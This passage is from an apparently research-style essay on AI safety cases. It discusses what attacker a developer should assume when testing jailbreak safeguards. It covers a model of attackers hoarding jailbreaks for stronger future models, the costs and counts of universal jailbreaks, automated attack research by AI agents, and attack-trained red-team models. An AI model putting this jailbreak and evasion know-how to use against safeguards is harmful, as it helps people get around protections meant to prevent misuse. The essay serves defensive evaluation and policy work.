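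Investigators also often have to infer that an attacker used AI at all. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists signs of AI use, such as very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords. These signs point to an AI agent but don't identify the model behind it. PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reports that officials think China-affiliated hackers using AI probably carried out recent intrusions at the CIA and FBI. A developer deciding what kind of attacker to assume would benefit greatly from knowing whether those hackers used a cheap open model, a jailbroken frontier model or one of their own.

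The frameworks attackers now use are noisy, so defenders notice them. The NCSC warns that future ones may be built for stealth. If some already are, public reports over-represent clumsy attackers with cheap tools.

Reports of new attack methods also arrive late. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November 2026, AI was helping software companies find far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and said it had begun in September. The two statements measure slightly different things, but they suggest that attackers can be using new methods for a couple of months before officials confirm it. A developer who waits for public evidence of a new kind of attacker will learn about it after the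 attacks have begun.

Investigators may also wrongly credit AI with some ordinary attacks, because security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe and fast automated scanning was common long before AI agents. All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks. Attempts to make biological weapons are so rare that there is almost nothing to observe, and a developer can't infer what a would-be bioterrorist would use from what ransomware gangs use.

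### Attackers who save a jailbreak for a better model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives another reason the worst attacks may be missing from the record. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix. An attacker who expects a much more capable model soon may therefore keep a good jailbreak secret until that model comes out.

The essay turns this into a small mathematical model. Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, so *h* is its half-life. The capability of the best models doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A jailbreak worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the chance that the jailbreak survives multiplied by what it would then be worth:

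U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Waiting one more month pays as long as the value grows by a larger percentage than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) and the chance of survival shrinks at a rate of (ln 2)/h. Setting the two equal gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If that number is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, METR's figure for the doubling time of time horizons. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, which means an average lifetime of 17.3 months. The best delay is then 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. After that delay, the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and would be worth about four times as much if it does, so its expected value is 1.9 times its value today. During those 13 months the developer's monitoring would find nothing, and a safety case that relied on the absence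 of serious jailbreaks would be misleading.

The result assumes that the attacker plans ahead. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups do, just as some stockpile unknown software flaws, but the essay gives only this analogy and no observed case. The result also assumes that developers keep strengthening their safeguards once they learn of an attack, since otherwise attackers would have no need to hide one. The essay describes this as broadly true of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not of every developer.

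The assumption about value matters a great deal, and according to the essay it could be wrong in either direction. If value doubled each time capability doubled, anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer, and so would never use it. If value levelled off because today's models can already do what the attacker wants, the attacker would gain little by waiting.

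Many attackers probably don't plan this way, because people usually prefer money now to money later, and a criminal may be arrested or lose interest while waiting. Suppose that, for these reasons, a payoff loses half its value to the attacker for every six months of delay. Combined with the jailbreak's 12-month half-life, this gives an effective half-life of four months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about six weeks.

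An attacker who saves a jailbreak for a future model can't be confident that it will still work. In Franco's tests, success rates against Anthropic's models changed a lot, and unevenly, between versions. Some jailbreaks are also too cheap to be worth saving. Automated search found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 for about $58 each, and an attacker who can get another at that price has no reason to save the first. Saving makes more sense for the best-defended models, where jailbreaks are scarce, but for those an attacker could instead collect a bounty of up to $26,000 from Anthropic straight away.

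The attackers in public reports don't look patient. They exploit old weaknesses with cheap models and try stolen credentials within seconds. But patient attackers would not appear in those reports, so the reports can't show how many there are. According to the essay, some skilled groups also haven't bothered with jailbreaks so far because the models were too weak to be useful to them. A developer's records of past attacks would give no warning of these groups either.

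Developers can influence the half-life, *h*. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker no longer benefits from waiting once *h* falls below about three months. If a developer used its own automated attacker to find and fix jailbreaks that quickly, a rational attacker would have no reason to hold one back, and monitoring would have a chance to catch it when it was used.

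## How the assumed attacker should change as models improve

Most attackers in public reports use cheap models against weak systems, and few seem to attack safeguards. A developer can't just assume those attackers in a safety case, because the case has to hold for months after release while attackers' tools keep improving. The developer needs a rule for choosing the assumed attacker and updating it. Researchers and companies have proposed or practised five such rules. The attacker could stay fixed, or could have whatever the public can get, the defended model with its safeguards on, that model with its safeguards off, or something stronger than the defended model.

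### A fixed attacker

The simplest rule is to keep the attacker the same for every model. Much of Anthropic's 2025 evidence about its classifiers came from human red-teamers, and a company could hire people of similar skill every year. Benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks also follow this rule. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests a model on ordinary safety prompts, then on the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Testers use the same techniques on every model, so the results are easy to compare.

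To meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a model must resist jailbreaks built from a fixed list of 67 mostly public components. Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that adapt to the target, but plan to add them in later versions. They describe these attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They consider a model clearly less secure than it could be if it fails the standard, but not necessarily secure if it passes.

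Of the 500 jailbreaks that experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test clearly exposes the two weaker products but, like any test with a fixed attacker, it can't show how much effort the two stronger ones would withstand. UK AISI's team did break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards.

If Panfilov and colleagues are right that people of constant skill fall behind as models improve, assuming a fixed human attacker will also make the developer's evidence look better every year, even if attackers with AI help do just as well as before.

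### Whatever the public can get

Clymer and colleagues follow this rule in their instructions for red teams, and the EU's Code of Practice supports a similar approach. Under this rule, the assumed attacker changes as the tools on the market change, but the evidence becomes outdated because a red team working in January could use only the tools available then.

The developer's choice among the available models also matters. In *Claudini*, agents based on two Chinese open-weight models did the same attack research. The best attack from Kimi K2.6 reached an error score of 0.28 and the best from GLM-5.1 reached 1.89 (lower is better). Ordinary tuning software, applied to the published attacks, reached 1.70. A developer who tested only with GLM-5.1 would have concluded that open-weight agents add nothing. Trying several models and counting the best result would be safer, since attackers will tell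 one another which model works.

### The defended model as attacker

A matched attacker with safeguards on is a customer who asks a product to help attack itself. Anyone with an account can try this, so developers should always test it. But they can learn little from the result about other attackers, because someone using a different model wouldn't face those safeguards.

With the attacking model's safeguards off, the test no longer depends on whether that model refuses. Anthropic runs Anvil this way. This is convenient because the developer has the attacking model as soon as it finishes the defended one, and doesn't need to guess what outsiders can get.

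Almost no outsider has an unguarded frontier model at release, but open-weight models reach about the same level three to ten months later, when many products are still on sale. Testing with an unguarded copy is therefore a reasonable way to forecast what the public will be able to do during the model's life.

### An attacker stronger than the defended model

OpenAI goes further with GPT-Red, a model it trained specifically to attack. Two reasons to assume an attacker stronger than the defended model are that a well-funded group might also train a model to attack, and that new models come out while the defended model stays the same. An attacker who was evenly matched in January may therefore be well ahead by December. On the median curve from Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker whose exam score rises from 80% to 90% while the target's stays at 80% succeeds on about twice as many requests.

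Whenever a developer trains a better model, it can use that model as a stronger attacker to test the older models it still sells. Panfilov and colleagues recommend measuring how well each new model attacks others before releasing it. This seems worth doing even for a model with excellent safeguards, because its release may weaken the safety cases of every model already on the market.

### Automated attack as the "minimum bar"

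*Claudini* argues that automated attack research by AI agents should be "the minimum bar for defense evaluation going forward". On this view, a claim of robustness isn't credible unless the defence has survived attacks that agents designed against it. *Claudini* also treats its agents' results as a lower bound on what such research can achieve, partly because the agents had to run a full attack to test each idea.

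This proposal concerns the method of attack rather than the strength of the attacking model, so a developer could combine it with any of the rules except a fixed attacker. It would rule out safety cases that rely only on human testers or a list of old jailbreaks. It sets a harsh test for closed models, because *Claudini*'s agents needed white-box access. A developer can give its own agents that access, but a failure would be hard to interpret when outsiders can't see inside the model. For a closed model, a fairer minimum would be attacks by agents that have only a customer's access, with white-box attacks as an additional, harder test.

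### Can attackers use a model whose safeguards hold?

Assuming that attackers use the model being defended can seem circular, because they could use it freely to break its safeguards only if they had already broken them.

This objection is weak because safeguards largely permit ordinary programming and research, which make up much of the work in attacking a model. *Claudini*'s main agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial coding products that presumably had their usual safeguards. They improved attacks over as many as 100 experiments at a time.

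Anthropic's results seem to contradict this, because Claude's safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic switched them on. But *Claudini*'s agents improved algorithms on open models, mostly by making those models print random text, while Anvil tries to get harmful answers from a guarded product. The Anvil test probably also used newer, stricter safeguards. A product may therefore refuse to attack a live model but still help with much of the preparation. Developers could measure how much it helps by repeating the *Claudini* experiment with each new product.

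The attacker also doesn't have to use the defended model. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of jailbreaking frontier models varies more than a hundredfold, and warn that someone refused by one model can try others. An attacker could use the least secure frontier model, or an open-weight model, to help attack the most secure one. Circularity is a real problem only while a developer's model is well ahead of everyone else's.

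### Crying wolf

Testing with an unguarded matched attacker may produce the false alarms that Clymer and colleagues warn about. If every frontier model fails against such an attacker, a pass-or-fail result can't help anyone decide which models to release.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by reporting how much effort the attack took, since that effort still differs between models that all break eventually. They can also test with two attackers, one with public tools and one with an unguarded model as capable as the one being defended. The first result would inform the current risk estimate, and the second would show how much worse the risk could get before the next review. If the risk stays below the threshold in both tests, the choice of attacker doesn't matter. If it exceeds the threshold only with the unguarded model, the developer might still release the defended model, but with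 an early review date and a plan for restricting access.

A developer can also make up for a stronger attacker by removing other advantages that red-teamers have over real attackers. Clymer and colleagues suggest, among other ways, making red-teamers fulfil requests in the order that a real project would need them, instead of starting with the easiest. Red-teamers could also be penalised heavily for submitting wrong information, because a novice who follows bad advice loses time. With these changes, the test might stay about as conservative as before even if the red team had an unguarded model. The developer should settle the changes before testing starts, since otherwise it could keep making the test easier until the model passes.

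Defenders also have some hope of withstanding harsh tests. Panfilov and colleagues conclude from the four unusually robust Llama models that heavy safety training can extend a system's useful life.

### Defenders have the models too

A developer can use its newest model before anyone else, without safeguards, and can see its classifiers' scores, so it can find and fix weaknesses before the public gets access. Attackers who later use the same model in the same way will mostly rediscover problems that the developer has already fixed. Someone who believes this could argue that better AI helps both sides equally, or even favours the defender, so the assumed attacker needn't change.

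The early access is an advantage, but the developer has to find nearly every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a model has 40 weaknesses and the developer has a 90% chance of finding each. On average, the developer misses four, and the chance of finding all 40 is only about 1.5%. If four remain and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, the attacker has a 34% chance of finding at least one. With ten such attackers working independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 98.5%. If they share what they find, all ten can use any weakness that one of them discovers.

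These numbers are invented. Attackers would probably do worse if they used the developer's own methods, but they would do better with different ones. Human testers found kinds of attack that Anvil had missed.

After release, how well safeguards hold up against attackers also depends on how quickly the developer can patch them. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Their test also triggers a patch whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests, because experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. That limit may be fair for laboratory work, but an AI agent running a cyberattack could use far more than three answers before the next daily update. The same test would therefore make patching look more effective than it is against such an attack.

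More computing power doesn't clearly favour defenders either. Panfilov and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2025), who concluded that attackers gain more from extra computing power than defenders do. That work predates current automated defences, including training against GPT-Red, so the balance could have shifted since.

### Building a dangerous tool in order to test

An automated attacker like GPT-Red is expensive to train and would be valuable to criminals. Smaller developers couldn't afford one, and if each large developer built its own, there would be several to steal.

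Not every test needs a purpose-built attacker, however, since *Claudini* got strong results with models that anyone can buy or download. Testing with an unguarded copy of the developer's own model adds less danger than it might seem, because the developer already has to protect that copy. A government institute could also keep one specially trained attacker and run it for several companies.

Publishing the tools is harder to justify. *Claudini* released all the attacks its agents found, along with the code for evaluating them. It argues that the weaknesses exist anyway and that secrecy helps only attackers who would find them on their own. But its agents relied on a library of earlier attacks, so each release gives the next attacker's agent more to build on. Developers could report how well their attackers did, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, without publishing the tools.

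### Different attackers and different harms

Safety cases should also assume a stronger attacker for fast harms than for slow ones, even when the same person is behind both. During a slow project, the developer has time to notice a better attack tool and respond, but with a fast harm it may learn that it assumed too weak an attacker only after the damage is done. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case works poorly for harms that come fast or need only a few answers from the model.

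| Who attacks | Slow project that needs many answers | Fast harm, or harm from a few answers |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The best public tools expected before the next review, including unguarded open-weight models | An unguarded matched attacker from the day of release |
| Criminal group | The same tools, with bought jailbreaks, stolen accounts and money for long automated searches | An unguarded matched attacker with many accounts |
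| State | A purpose-built attacker, and possibly stolen weights | The same, with little reason to expect safeguards alone to hold |

Novices' resources are changing fastest. A novice with $30,000 can't hire a skilled red team for long, but can rent hardware to run an open-weight model or buy a jailbreak. Developers should therefore not assume that novices are bad at breaking safeguards just because they know little biology or programming.

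Criminal groups have more money and can buy accounts in bulk, so bans disrupt them less. A developer that assumed every criminal group had an unguarded frontier model would overstate the risk from ordinary cybercrime, where attackers have little need for the defended model. The assumption would be right for attacks that only a frontier model makes possible.

A developer probably can't show that its safeguards would withstand a determined state, which could train its own model to attack them and try to steal the weights. A better argument is that the defended model adds little to what the state can already do with its own experts and models. That argument weakens as models overtake the experts, and it already looks doubtful for a model like Mythos 5. The developer then has to rely more on securing the weights, limiting who gets access and helping likely targets defend themselves.

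A safety case also has to cover many possible requests for each type of harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with harder ones. This approach is especially useful for cyber safeguards, which have to allow a lot of legitimate security work.

### How quickly a safety case goes out of date

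*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a safety case left unrevised for a year would face models with time horizons about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

Open-weight models follow some months behind. If the defended model was at the frontier when it came out, and open-weight models improve at the same rate as closed ones, the best open-weight model's time horizon at the next review, as a multiple of the defended model's, is

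multiple = 2^((R − L) / 3.6)

Here *R* is the number of months between release and review, and *L* is the open-weight lag in months. The table uses lags of four months, from general indexes, and nine months, from private benchmarks.

| Months until review | Newest closed models, safeguards on | Best open-weight model, four-month lag | Best open-weight model, nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 0.6 times | 0.2 times |
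| 3 | 1.8 times | 0.8 times | 0.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 4.7 times | 1.8 times |

A developer that reviews its safety case every three months could test with an unguarded copy of the defended model, which would still be somewhat stronger than the open-weight models released before the next review. A developer that waits a year would need to test with a model stronger than the defended one, and may not have one at release. Frequent reviews therefore let a developer assume a weaker attacker, which also reduces the risk of false alarms.

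The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% would put the yearly multiple between about 8 and 13. The time horizons are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, correcting for that could change the doubling time.

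A time horizon ten times as long doesn't mean an attacker ten times as good, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where difficulty hardly rises. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models are past that range, so another tenfold increase would probably represent a large gain in ability, but it is unknown how much better it would make them at breaking safeguards.

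Progress also looks slower outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also lag on tasks that need judgement, and that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work whose results are hard to check.

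The fast trend may apply better to finding jailbreaks than to planning a biological attack, because an attacker soon sees whether a jailbreak has worked. But bans and monitoring complicate attacks on a live product in ways a benchmark doesn't, so the tenfold figure is probably closer to an upper estimate for these attacks.

The pace of improvement could also increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Developers therefore know more than outsiders about how soon stronger attackers will arrive, and should use that knowledge when they set review dates.

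### Review dates and triggers

Judging by the table, current reviews are mostly too infrequent. The law firm BCLP reads the EU's Code of Practice as requiring a reassessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are doubts about the developer's safety framework. Another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says developers must also run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points and repeat the full risk assessment before they update their report on a model. A developer that reassessed only once a year could face attackers with far better tools than those used in its tests.

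Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. An outside reviewer could ask which AI tools the red team had, which Anthropic's published policy does not specify.

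Clymer and colleagues prefer to keep testing for as long as the model is available. They also suggest that the developer rehearse its response before release to learn how long a fix really takes.

A developer that can't test continuously should at least name the events that reopen its safety case. Panfilov and colleagues propose one, which is the release of a substantially stronger open-weight model. The evidence about automated attackers suggests several more:

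- the developer's own automated attacker, or a published one, starts to succeed much more often or with far fewer requests
- the developer or a competitor releases a model that is much better at attacking other models
- somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, or its price on underground markets falls sharply
- investigators report attackers using a kind of tool that the safety case left out

These triggers need numerical thresholds, because "substantially stronger" is easy to argue about when a release is at stake. For example, a developer could commit to repeating its tests within two weeks whenever an open-weight model exceeds the defended model's score on a named cyber benchmark. The tests needn't take long, since Anvil found serious jailbreaks within 48 hours.

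A trigger still comes too late for the fastest harms, because attackers can download a new open-weight model as soon as the developer can. For those harms, the developer has to test against the stronger attacker beforehand and use the trigger only to check its forecast.

Updating the rest of the argument is slower than repeating a test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that developers who update safety cases continuously have to verify a constant flow of new evidence, track its versions and work out which claims each change affects. There are no common standards for this yet, and little reliable software. A developer could start with the few claims that depend most on the attacker's tools, such as the effort needed to evade safeguards and the time the developer has to respond, and leave the rest for the scheduled review.

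The safety case should also specify what happens if nobody completes the review on time. The developer bears the burden of proof when it first releases a model, and it would be odd to lift that burden once the evidence is out of date. One option is to automatically limit access to the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users until the developer has repeated its tests with current tools.
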